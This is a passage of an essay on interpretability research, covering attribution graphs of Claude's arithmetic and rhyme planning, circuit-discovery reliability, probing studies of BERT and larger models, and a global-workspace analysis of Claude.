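The graph of how Claude adds 36 and 59 matched neither of the two guesses offered in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). The guesses were that Claude had memorised a huge table of sums, or that it used the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the one.

Claude adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. On one path, features for the approximate size of each number lead to a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which leads to "the sum is near 92". On another, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to "the sum ends in 5". Together, these results give 95.

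Interventions largely supported this. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, Claude answered 98, so the approximate path still worked and only the last digit changed. Suppressing the final 9 gave 91. Counting the remaining digit twice would explain the 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but not the 91, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

The step in the middle, which combines a 6 and a 9, is the part a person would be most likely to leave out of a sketch. Ameisen and colleagues show why the replacement needs it. Before the threshold, a feature that reads the two numbers directly has a value of the form $f(a)+g(b)$. Suppose it should be active whenever the sum is 5, so for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. Because

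$$[f(1)+g(4)]+[f(2)+g(3)]=[f(1)+g(3)]+[f(2)+g(4)],$$

if both brackets on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't add up to 5. So no single step can lead from the two numbers to a general feature for their sum. The model first needs features for narrower combinations, which the researchers compare to entries in a lookup table. Someone could have derived this step from the architecture alone, but an ordinary knowledge of arithmetic wouldn't suggest it.

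The search built on earlier work, however. Nikankin and colleagues had already described arithmetic in language models as a collection of heuristics, and Ameisen and colleagues borrowed their method of plotting when each feature is active. The graph added the lookup step and the connections between heuristics.

Starting from the network, the researchers also found that the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is active in some academic citations. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for example, appeared in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with one for adding two 9s, Claude's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Researchers who began with a sketch of addition would probably have tested it only on sums and missed how widely Claude uses this step.

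When asked how it got 95, Claude answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. It presumably learned this explanation from text that people wrote. Asking a model how it does something is therefore a poor way to get a sketch, because the answer may be what a person would have guessed.

### Planning a rhyme

The poetry study is a clearer test, because the researchers started with a sketch that was wrong. They gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic reports that the team set out to show that Claude doesn't plan ahead. They expected it to write word by word until the end of the line, then choose a word that both rhymed and made sense. If so, the graph would have had two parallel paths at the last word, one for rhyme and one for meaning.

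Lindsey and colleagues traced "rabbit" backwards to the line break before the second line. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active there, and features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them. They then suppressed and added features at this point. With "rabbit" suppressed, Claude wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they injected either "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, Claude ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. It often built the whole line around that word, for example by writing about a meadow to end with "green".

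The same intervention, applied at each token in turn, changed the final word only at the line break. This is good evidence that the features there carry a plan, since features that merely made "rabbit" more likely in general should also have had some effect later in the line.

Claude may not always plan in this way. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Claude may have improvised, or the replacement model may have lacked a feature for the planned word. The method can't distinguish between these two cases.

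Many people write couplets by planning the rhyme first, so anyone comparing sketches could have listed planning next to improvisation. A probe at the line break might then have found the planned word. This case therefore doesn't prove, as is often claimed, that bottom-up searches find what nobody would guess. It shows more narrowly that researchers who wrongly expected improvisation could correct their mistake using the graph, because they didn't have to decide in advance where to look. Modular addition is different because few people would have thought of the right algorithm at all.

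Lindsey and colleagues argue that finding a hypothesis will often be the hardest part of interpretability, especially as models become more capable. They say their graphs revealed mechanisms they wouldn't have guessed, but call this judgment subjective because they neither registered their guesses beforehand nor ran a blinded comparison. Their poem example is the best evidence they have, since there they at least report what they expected.

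### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues found that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published cases as successes and as a biased sample. The Claude results are therefore selected in much the same way as published sketches, although here the researchers report a rough success rate.

The most serious gap is in explaining attention. The method fixes each head's attention weights, so the graph includes the information a head moves but not why the head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues show this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again. The graph shows that Claude outputs "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but it omits the matching of the two "Aunts", which is the central step in an induction circuit. In a multiple-choice question, the graph similarly omits how the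 model determined which answer was correct.

The same limitation should affect the task with John and Mary, which GPT-2 solves by steering attention away from the repeated name. An attribution graph of that sentence would probably connect "Mary" to the answer but show little about why the model didn't answer "John". Researchers found induction and indirect object identification, two of the best-known circuits in language models, with older methods that examine attention directly.

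Error nodes cause a different problem. They affect later features but have no inputs, so tracing stops there. When the researchers gave Claude a disguised request for malicious software, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why Claude refused.

The graphs also show only active features, so they can miss mechanisms that depend on a feature being switched off. The researchers found that Claude declines by default to answer questions about people, and answers when features for a familiar name suppress that default. Many people would have expected the opposite, that Claude answers by default and declines when a name is unfamiliar. A plain graph for a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan wouldn't reveal the mechanism, because the "can't answer" features are inactive there. The researchers found it by comparing the question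 with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Choosing that comparison requires a hunch that familiarity matters, so one of the method's most surprising results depended partly on a hypothesis.

Researchers reintroduce human categories when they label and group features. Features are often narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Someone has to decide that a dozen or so different features belong together in a box labelled "say 'during'". The researchers tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

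Labels can also be wrong, and such mistakes are easy to notice only in a domain as tidy as addition. The researchers first labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5", based on ordinary text. After plotting its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, they corrected the label to adding a 6 and a 9. A similar mistake in the features for refusing requests could easily go undetected, because nobody can list every possible request. The simplified diagram at the end of the process is therefore also a functional sketch, because a person chose its boxes, though it is better supported than a guess.

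Some researchers try to avoid the imitation altogether by decomposing the model's weights instead of its activations. In parameter decomposition, they look for simple pieces that add up to each weight matrix,

$$W\approx\sum_c W_c,$$

and train the pieces so that only a few are needed for any one input. Each piece is then a candidate for something the network does, whereas a feature is a candidate for something it represents. A separate imitation can reproduce Claude's outputs by its own route, but here the parts come from the network's own weights. People still have to interpret the pieces, and removing a piece without harm on the inputs tested leaves open what happens on others. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues listed this among approaches that had shown early success in small-scale settings.

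### One circuit for two tasks

An attribution graph covers a single prompt. Most automated searches instead estimate how much each connection matters on every example in a dataset, average these estimates, and keep the connections with the highest scores, producing one circuit for the whole dataset. Rai and colleagues call this workflow "hypothesis-driven", where the hypothesis is that the model handles every example of a task by the same mechanism. Researchers can assume this without first drawing a flowchart of the task.

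To see what happens when the assumption is false, they mixed two tasks in equal numbers. One was simple addition, such as "10 + 50 =". The other was binding, in which the prompt says which object is in which box and the model has to name the object in one of them. They measured how well each circuit $C$ recovered the behaviour of the full model $G$:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

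Here $m$ is the right answer's lead over a chosen wrong answer, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. A circuit scores 1 if it matches the full model, 0 if it matches the ablated one, and below 0 if it does worse than the ablated one. The table gives the scores for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B, each limited to 5% of the model's connections.

| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on binding |
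|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half addition, half binding | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks were useless on each other's examples, but the mixed circuit was at least as good on both. A researcher could not tell from its scores that it contains two mechanisms, but could tell by comparing its connections with those of the separate circuits. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

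These figures also suggest that the separate circuits included unnecessary connections. All three circuits had the same number of connections, so the mixed circuit contained only 43% of the addition circuit, yet it did addition equally well. More than half of the addition circuit's connections were apparently unnecessary, unless connections from the binding circuit happened to replace them. Someone who tried to assign a role to every component of the addition circuit would have spent much of their effort on parts that hardly mattered.

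### How often variants share a circuit

Rai and colleagues tested whether the examples within a single task share a mechanism. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the difficulty or the kind of item but not the relation between input and answer. For example, in the task with John and Mary, they used three people instead of two, or letters instead of names. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others of the same kind, in up to three models.

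| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Both circuits transferred in only 43 of 136 pairs, about a third. Most of the remaining pairs are hard to interpret as evidence of mechanistic diversity. When only one circuit transfers, the harder variant may use the same steps as the easier one plus an extra step. A single sketch with an optional box could then cover both. Rai and colleagues say that one mechanism may contain the other. They also counted a circuit as failing whenever its shortfall exceeded measurement noise, so some failures may be small. The clearest evidence of diversity comes from the 7 pairs, about 5%, in which neither circuit worked on the other variant.

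Binding also contributes 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already found, by testing rival sketches, that models find items in different ways depending on their position in a list, and the binding results fit this. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B model, the circuit for questions about the first item scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for neighbouring positions shared more connections than circuits for distant ones, as expected if the mechanism changes gradually along the list. The two studies used very different methods, which makes the result more credible than either study alone would.

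### Letting the model sort the examples

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the examples before looking for circuits:

1. For each example, score how much every connection contributes to the answer.
2. Keep the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total, and record only whether each connection is in the set.
3. Compress these long lists to 20 numbers per example.
4. Use a standard clustering algorithm to group examples with similar numbers.
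5. Find a separate circuit for each group with any existing method.

The sorting doesn't use the labels of individual examples. On a mixture of name questions and repeated sequences in GPT-2, it produced seven groups, each containing examples of only one task. Circuits from the sequence groups scored near zero on almost all name questions, as did circuits from the name groups on repeated sequences. Circuits from random groups worked about equally well on both tasks.

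Within a task, sorting was less reliable. For the 7 pairs in which neither circuit had transferred, sorting always put most examples of one variant in one group and most examples of the other in the second group. In 4 of the 7, each group's circuit also worked clearly better on one variant than on the other, compared with 2 of 7 for random groups. With so few pairs, that difference isn't convincing by itself. For the other 129 pairs, sorting wasn't consistently better than random grouping.

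The researchers also set the number of groups within a task to the number of variants they had written. When the algorithm chose the number itself, it made too many, so the method needed a human count of the variants where it mattered most. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses about where mechanisms differ, which is about as much as the evidence supports. A person still has to identify what the members of a group have in common.

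### Many circuits for one set of examples

Even perfect sorting of the examples wouldn't guarantee a single answer. The two GPT-2 subnetworks that Chen and colleagues found for the task with John and Mary barely overlapped, although they came from the same examples. They then repeated the search 20 times, still penalising overlap. The 20 subnetworks had about 930 connections each and averaged more than 99% accuracy, but only 11 connections appeared in all of them. Without the penalty, the subnetworks still had only 20 connections in common.

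Ordinary search methods are unstable too. For example, the circuit that ACDC returns depends on the order in which it visits the heads of a layer, even though their numbering is arbitrary. When only this order changed, the circuits had about 353 connections on average, of which 174 were common to all. A different method gave more consistent circuits when they had to reproduce GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next word than when they only had to give the right name. The least similar pair shared 34% of the connections that appeared in either circuit under the first requirement, and 6% under the second. A more demanding behaviour can be reproduced in fewer ways, which matches what happened when small networks learned several logic gates at once.

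Chen and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, many different circuits must exist. In the proof, each connection adds a little to the right name's lead, and very different sets of connections can add up to nearly the same total. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 connections from 100, so near-ties are unavoidable. The proof applies to subnetworks running alone and does not address how the full model computes its answer.

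The smallest subnetwork they found has three connections: from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the values of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. Alone, it picks the right name 86.7% of the time. That head is one of the negative name movers in Wang and colleagues' circuit, which lower the score of whatever name they attend to. With its other inputs removed, it should attend about equally to every word so far. It would then lower the score of "John" twice and of "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" with the higher score. If this explanation is right, the subnetwork solves the task by counting, with a head that normally lowers the right answer's score, and a simple, accurate description of the subnetwork would be wrong about how the full GPT-2 does the task.

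The ablation results for these three connections are harder to understand. Cutting any one of them left the full model's accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. Chen and colleagues conclude that no single connection is indispensable. But the three form a chain, so the first cut should already have broken it, and it isn't obvious why a second should do so much more damage.

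### What a graph adds to a sketch

A bottom-up search that finds the steps of a sketch is better evidence for the sketch than a high IIA from a mapping trained to fit it. The features in the Dallas graph were learned by imitating Claude on text of all kinds, with no instruction to look for states or capitals, yet they included a group for Texas. The evidence would be even stronger if the person labelling the features hadn't seen the prompt, since anyone who reads "the state containing Dallas" will be looking for Texas.

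Failing to find a step is much weaker evidence than finding one. The step may lie in the attention weights or in an error node, or the replacement model may have split it into features that nobody grouped together. The improvisation sketch failed because the researchers found a planned word at the line break and could change the line by changing that word. If they had only failed to find separate paths for rhyme and meaning, the model might still have been improvising.

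Bottom-up search is better at adding to a sketch than at refuting one. It added a shortcut to the Dallas sketch and a lookup step to the addition sketch. The original steps are still useful, but both additions would change what a researcher should expect from an intervention. For example, if a researcher blocks the Texas step, Claude may still reach "Austin" through the shortcut.

The time and computation each approach needs also affect which to try first. Lindsey and colleagues report that the main steps in a successful graph can stand out within ten minutes and that the overall picture is usually clear in one or two hours, although checking it takes longer. This is much faster than starting a research project for each guess. But someone must first train the replacement, which Ameisen and colleagues estimate would take nearly 4,000 hours on one high-end chip for a model with 9 billion parameters.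 A laboratory that wants to explain many behaviours of one model can use the same replacement for all of them. For a single narrow task, especially one that depends on attention, writing down and testing two or three sketches probably still takes less time and computation.

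## Evidence from decompositions borrowed from linguistics and brain science

Researchers can sometimes borrow a functional decomposition instead of devising one. Linguists and neuroscientists divided language and thought into parts long before anyone trained a language model, and several teams have now looked for those divisions inside models. These decompositions cover far more than a single task such as adding 36 and 59, and their creators couldn't have adjusted them to suit a particular network.

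Finding such a division in a model doesn't mean that the division helped anyone find a circuit. A model might handle grammar and arithmetic in separate places, and a researcher could know this without knowing how the model does either.

### The language pipeline in BERT

Older programs for analysing text worked as a pipeline. One module labelled each word's part of speech, and another worked out the grammatical structure. Later modules identified names, who did what to whom (semantic roles) and which expressions referred to the same thing (coreference).

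Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, tested whether BERT represents linguistic information in the same order as that pipeline, although nobody had designed it to. They froze the weights of a 24-layer version and trained probes on eight labelling tasks. Each probe received only the activations at the words it had to label, so any information it had about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

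They located each kind of information in two ways. In one, a probe read a weighted mixture of all the layers and learned the weights $s_\ell$ itself, which gives an average layer of $\sum_\ell \ell\,s_\ell$. In the other, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded the improvement $\Delta_\ell$ that layer $\ell$ brought. The average

$$\frac{\sum_{\ell\ge1}\ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell\ge1}\Delta_\ell}$$

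is roughly the layer at which the probe first labels an example correctly. It leaves out examples that need no context, which include most parts of speech.

Both measures gave the pipeline's order: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles, coreference. The order was much the same in a 12-layer BERT. But the two measures placed the steps in different layers. For many tasks, most of the improvement came in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were higher for layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early improvement to easy examples, whose labels a probe can predict from shallow statistics.

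Individual sentences often did not follow the pipeline order. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "Toronto" as a place, then changed the label to an organisation, the sports team, after identifying it as the thing being smoked. A strict pipeline would settle the type of name before its role in the sentence and could not revise the type afterwards.

The averages can also mislead. Suppose BERT resolves easy examples at layer 2 and hard ones at layer 12, whatever the task. A dataset in which 80% of the examples are easy would then have an average of layer 4, and one in which 20% are easy would have an average of layer 10. The two tasks would look like successive stages even though BERT treats them identically. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021) concerns hidden factors of this kind, and in 2022 Niu, Lu and Penn turned the original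 claim into a question with a paper called *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*

Even a reliable order would show only when information becomes readable, not how BERT uses it, as Tenney and colleagues acknowledge. Showing that one step feeds the next would require changing the grammatical information in an early layer and checking that the semantic roles change as the pipeline predicts.

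There is therefore decent evidence for a rough division in BERT, in which grammar tends to be readable at earlier layers than meaning. The pipeline did little to guide the search for circuits. Researchers used it to choose which labels to train probes on, and the probes produced a rough map of the layers where each kind of information can be read. The map doesn't identify any attention heads or explain how BERT works out what a pronoun refers to.

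### Grammar and reasoning in five models

Neuroscientists have found brain regions that respond to sentences but not to mathematics, music or computer code. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues draw on this work to distinguish formal linguistic competence (getting the form of language right) from functional competence (using language to reason, recall facts or follow a story). They suggest that language models might improve at functional competence if they kept the two as separate as the brain does.

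In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for this separation in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. Their five formal tasks included making verbs agree with subjects and forming plurals of invented words ("one trult, two trults"). The five functional tasks included the John and Mary task, tracking which object is in which box, and recalling capitals. For each task, they estimated how much each connection mattered and kept the smallest set of top-ranked connections that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. These circuits contained, on average, 0.7% to 3% of a model's connections.

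They then compared circuits in two ways. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Cross-task faithfulness is how well the circuit for one task performs another when the rest of the model receives misleading activations. If the brain's division holds in the model, two formal circuits should score high on both measures, and a formal and a functional circuit should score low.

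| Pair of circuits | Median IoU | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

The IoU figures give little support to the idea of a single language region. Two formal circuits overlapped only slightly more than a formal and a functional one. Overlap was greater when tasks had narrower similarities. The circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country had an IoU of 0.43, and those for three tasks that involve keeping track of people or objects had an average IoU of 0.27.

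Some of the overlap came from the MLP layers, all of which were in every circuit. Hanna and colleagues call them an "MLP backbone". Removing this backbone shrank the circuits by at least half but lowered the median IoU only from 0.11 to 0.10.

Cross-task faithfulness supported the division more. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks fell into one group, separate from the functional tasks. The grouping was clearer when they built the circuits from whole components or from individual numbers in the components' outputs. They argue that this measure is informative because IoU counts a trivial connection as much as a vital one, so two circuits that share a few vital connections can have a low IoU and still perform each other's tasks.

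But 0.11 is a low score: a circuit that recovers 85% of its own task typically recovers about 11% of another formal task. These models seem to have separate mechanisms for different points of grammar, with some similarities between them, rather than a general grammar module.

### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested a finer division in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. Neuroscientists associate different brain networks with language, formal reasoning, reasoning about the physical world and reasoning about other people. The researchers assembled 46 tasks across these four domains and ran them on six models trained to follow instructions, with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

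Every example had an original and an alternative version with different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". For each MLP neuron, the researchers estimated its importance as

$$\bigl(z_i^{\text{original}}-z_i^{\text{alternative}}\bigr)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i},$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's activation and $m$ measures the model's preference for the right answer. A neuron scores high if it responds to the change in the question and also affects the answer. The researchers kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, between 1,311 and 2,523 per model, and measured their overlap with the same ratio as Hanna and colleagues.

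They also tested each set of neurons on other tasks. While a model answered a question from a second task, they replaced the activations of the first task's neurons with the values those neurons had on the alternative version of the question. The table gives the results, averaged over the six models.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on the domain's other tasks (points) | Accuracy lost on other domains (points) |
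|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Overall, the overlap is 12.9% against 3.0%, and the replacements cause a loss of 25.9 points against 2.5. Formal reasoning dominates these averages because it supplies 190 of the 290 pairs of tasks within a domain. If each domain is weighted equally, the loss within a domain is about 19 points. For social reasoning, the difference between the two losses wasn't statistically significant.

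Han and colleagues had an algorithm sort the tasks into four groups by shared neurons. The groups largely matched the four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. The researchers chose the number of groups, but the algorithm wasn't given the tasks' domains.

Similar wording within each domain does not seem to explain the result, since grouping the tasks by the similarity of their prompts matched the domains much less well, at 0.39 for the best of four measures. The same analysis on GPT-2, which can do the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning tasks, separated language from the rest but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

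These controls don't rule out an effect of similar answers. All nine arithmetic tasks end in a number, and the researchers measured neurons at the last token before the answer. Neurons that favour numbers over other words could matter there for all nine tasks. GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both versions of a reasoning question, so such neurons had little difference to respond to. Seven of the nine physical tasks also share a template. I doubt these similarities explain the whole pattern, since the formal domain also includes logic puzzles and short programs with quite different answers, but they could explain part of it.

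The comparison with the brain is also less direct than the title suggests. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of their tasks have never been tested on people in a scanner. They assigned those tasks to brain networks based on what each network generally does.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Hanna and colleagues found no unified language region, and a year later Han and colleagues reported one that barely affects other tasks. The two teams disagree partly because they counted different things.

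When Han and colleagues kept the top 5% of neurons in their ranking instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them, a ratio of 1.4. Hanna and colleagues' medians of 0.15 and 0.11 also have a ratio of about 1.4. The match may be a coincidence, since Han's team counted neurons and Hanna's counted connections, but a circuit large enough to do a whole task would plausibly include many general-purpose parts. Specialised neurons could well sit at the top of the ranking, with shared ones below them.

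Han and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a unit inside an MLP layer, while Hanna and colleagues use it to mean one of the numbers that a component writes to the residual stream, each of which many MLP neurons jointly determine. Low overlap in the second sense is therefore compatible with high overlap in the first.

The two studies also use different tasks. Three of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks test whether words like "this" and "these" agree with the noun, and several of their arithmetic tasks use the same kind of sum, written in digits or in words. Such near-duplicates raise the overlap within a domain, as the two tasks about capitals did for Hanna and colleagues. Han and colleagues point out, however, that Hanna and colleagues' functional category mixes several kinds of reasoning that the brain handles separately.

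The studies agree most when they test what the parts do. A circuit for one formal task does other formal tasks better than functional ones, and damaging language neurons harms language tasks far more than reasoning. The studies still disagree about how much machinery different points of grammar share, which may be because the later study used much larger models. Running both methods on the same models and tasks while varying the size of the circuits could settle this.

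Both studies also provide evidence about whether current models process text in a pipeline. Han and colleagues found many language neurons in early layers, while those for all three kinds of reasoning were concentrated in the middle and later layers. They suggest that current models first parse the text and then reason about the result. Hanna and colleagues found that circuits for functional tasks don't generally contain the circuits for formal ones, which seems to count against this. But both teams compared prompts with nearly the same grammar, so a model would parse both versions in much the same way and neither method would detect the parsing. The evidence for a pipeline in current models is therefore weak, and it concerns two broad stages, not the five in BERT.

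Neither study shows that the brain's division of capacities led anyone to a circuit. The researchers used the division to choose and group tasks, and software found the important parts of the model from pairs of prompts. The division couldn't have helped much more, because it lists capacities without showing how they connect or breaking any of them into steps. A researcher who wants to know how a model adds or makes a verb agree with its subject still needs a proposed breakdown of that task into steps.

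### A global workspace in Claude

Global workspace theory specifies how information flows between components. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel, mostly outside awareness. Information becomes available for report and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to many processors. The workspace has limited capacity, so information has to compete for entry.

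Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for something similar in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), mainly using Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took five predictions from the theory. Claude should be able to report what is in the workspace, hold something there on request, use the workspace for intermediate steps of reasoning, and apply many different operations to its contents. Automatic tasks should not need the workspace.

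They began with the first prediction and built a tool to find representations that Claude is ready to put into words. For each layer $\ell$, they computed

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The derivative measures how a small change in the residual stream at position $t$ affects the final layer at the same position or a later one, $t'$. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. Combining $J_\ell$ with the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Averaged over many contexts, adding the "spider" direction makes Claude more likely to write "spider" now or later.

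The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The J-space part of an activation is the part that a few J-lens directions, usually no more than 25, can reproduce. This part never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

They tested the predictions mainly by swapping one word's direction for another's:

- **Report.** Claude thought of a sport and was about to write "Soccer". After a swap from "Soccer" to "Rugby", it wrote "Rugby".
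- **Control.** Asked to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, Claude copied the sentence while "orange" topped the lens readout. Being told to ignore a topic also brought it into the lens, though less often.
- **Reasoning.** For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. A swap to "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 such questions, swaps of this kind succeeded 70% of the time.
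- **Broadcast.** Swapping "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Over 16 different operations on countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength.
- **Selectivity.** With a Spanish passage, a swap from "Spanish" to "French" changed which language Claude named and which famous author it suggested. But Claude still continued the passage in Spanish, and it still noticed a French sentence in the middle.

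"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, but Claude relied on it only in some of them. Reading an intermediate step off a model therefore does not by itself show that the model relies on that step.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of a representation. They split concept representations found without the lens into a J-space part and a remainder, then swapped each part separately.

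| What they swapped | New item among the top five reports | New answer to a two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space part of the representation | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the relevant J-space contents held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The researchers chose these directions for their effect on what Claude says, which partly guarantees the results in the middle column. The right-hand column is better evidence, because they chose the "spider" direction for its effect on the word "spider", not on the number 8. That direction could still have contained a trace of the answer that produced the effect, so they compared swapping the intermediate step with swapping the answer. Swapping the intermediate step took effect earlier, by about 17% of the network's depth, as expected if Claude first identifies the animal and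 then works out how many legs it has.

The broadcast result is weaker because even the double-strength swap worked only about half the time. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Claude may calculate with small numbers outside the workspace, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them. Gurnee and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

The researchers say that people's intuitions don't always reveal which tasks need the J-space, and suggest that one could define automatic tasks as those that don't need it. Under that definition, the prediction about automatic tasks can't fail. It can be tested only on tasks that someone has classified as automatic beforehand.

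### What the workspace study leaves open

Gurnee and colleagues have evidence that Claude has the workspace described by global workspace theory and some of the broadcasting, but they don't claim to have found the theory's whole architecture. Claude has no obviously separate input processors. Information passes through its layers once for each token, while the brain's workspace depends on signals that loop back. The researchers saw some competition for entry to the workspace but don't know whether it resembles the sudden "ignition" that neuroscientists describe.

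The lens's readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model, and its basic version covers only concepts that a single token can express. Claude may therefore be using a concept even when the word for it is missing from the readout.

They take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the work does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

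Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the modern version of global workspace theory, wrote a commentary on the study at Anthropic's invitation. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they describe several rounds of discussion with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, during which the study changed partly in response to their questions. The discussions probably improved the experiments, but they also mean that Dehaene and Naccache were commenting on work they had helped to shape.

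Of the borrowed decompositions, Dehaene and Naccache's global workspace model did the most to guide a search. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* credits the model with inspiring much of the work. It gave the researchers a reason to compare naming a passage's language with continuing the passage, which they might not have tried if they had only been reading words off the J-lens. Finding the directions depended less on theory. The J-lens refines an older tool, the logit lens, which reads intermediate activations as if they were final ones, and Gurnee and colleagues say the logit lens already captures much of the same structure.

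They found a set of directions that many circuits may read from and write to, but they did not find a circuit. The lens shows "spider" but not which heads and neurons derived it from "spins webs", or which ones then produced the 8. It can, however, suggest the steps of a sketch before anyone has drawn one. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the lens on Claude Opus 4.5 showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers, and further swaps of activations confirmed that Claude used the values in that order.

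## Where artificial networks differ from brains, and what that changes

The arguments for and against functional sketches draw heavily on brain research, so it matters how alike brains and artificial networks are. According to *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, the two fields share their goals, concepts and methods, and differ in principle only because a trained network is easier to access than a brain. They also run into the same problems. For instance, neuroscientists long suspected that the brain recognises speech by first cutting it into segments. When they looked for this step, they found it useful to set aside the connections between neurons and study the rhythms of whole groups. Interpretability researchers made a similar move from single neurons to directions in activation space.

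Better access to a network's internals makes a functional decomposition of a language model easier to check than one of the mind, but doesn't change how likely it is to be right. Networks also acquire their parts under different pressures than brains do, and some write out part of their computation as text. These two differences affect whether the steps in a decomposition exist at all.

### Complete records and exact repeats

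A researcher can read every weight and activation in a network and repeat a run exactly, but can do neither with a brain. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* points out that neurons may fire differently in identical experiments, and that technical and ethical constraints limit what researchers can record or disturb. The standard test of a proposed decomposition in a network is to swap one representation for another, which is often technically infeasible in a brain.

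A network can be rerun under exactly the same conditions, so if its output changes after a swap of activations, the swap caused the change. A neuroscientist would first have to show that the change was larger than the ordinary variation between trials. Only people with the weights have this advantage, because outsiders who use a model through its developer's interface can't inspect or alter its activations.

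Access to a network's internals makes a functional sketch easier to test, but no more likely to be right. Biologists have mapped all the neurons and connections of the worm *C. elegans*, and the map was not enough to explain how the worm behaves. When tests are easy to run, a researcher can also try many mappings between her sketch and the network and keep one that fits by chance. Easy testing therefore helps her only if she writes down the sketch beforehand and sets aside some prompts for the final test.

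### States that a network never enters

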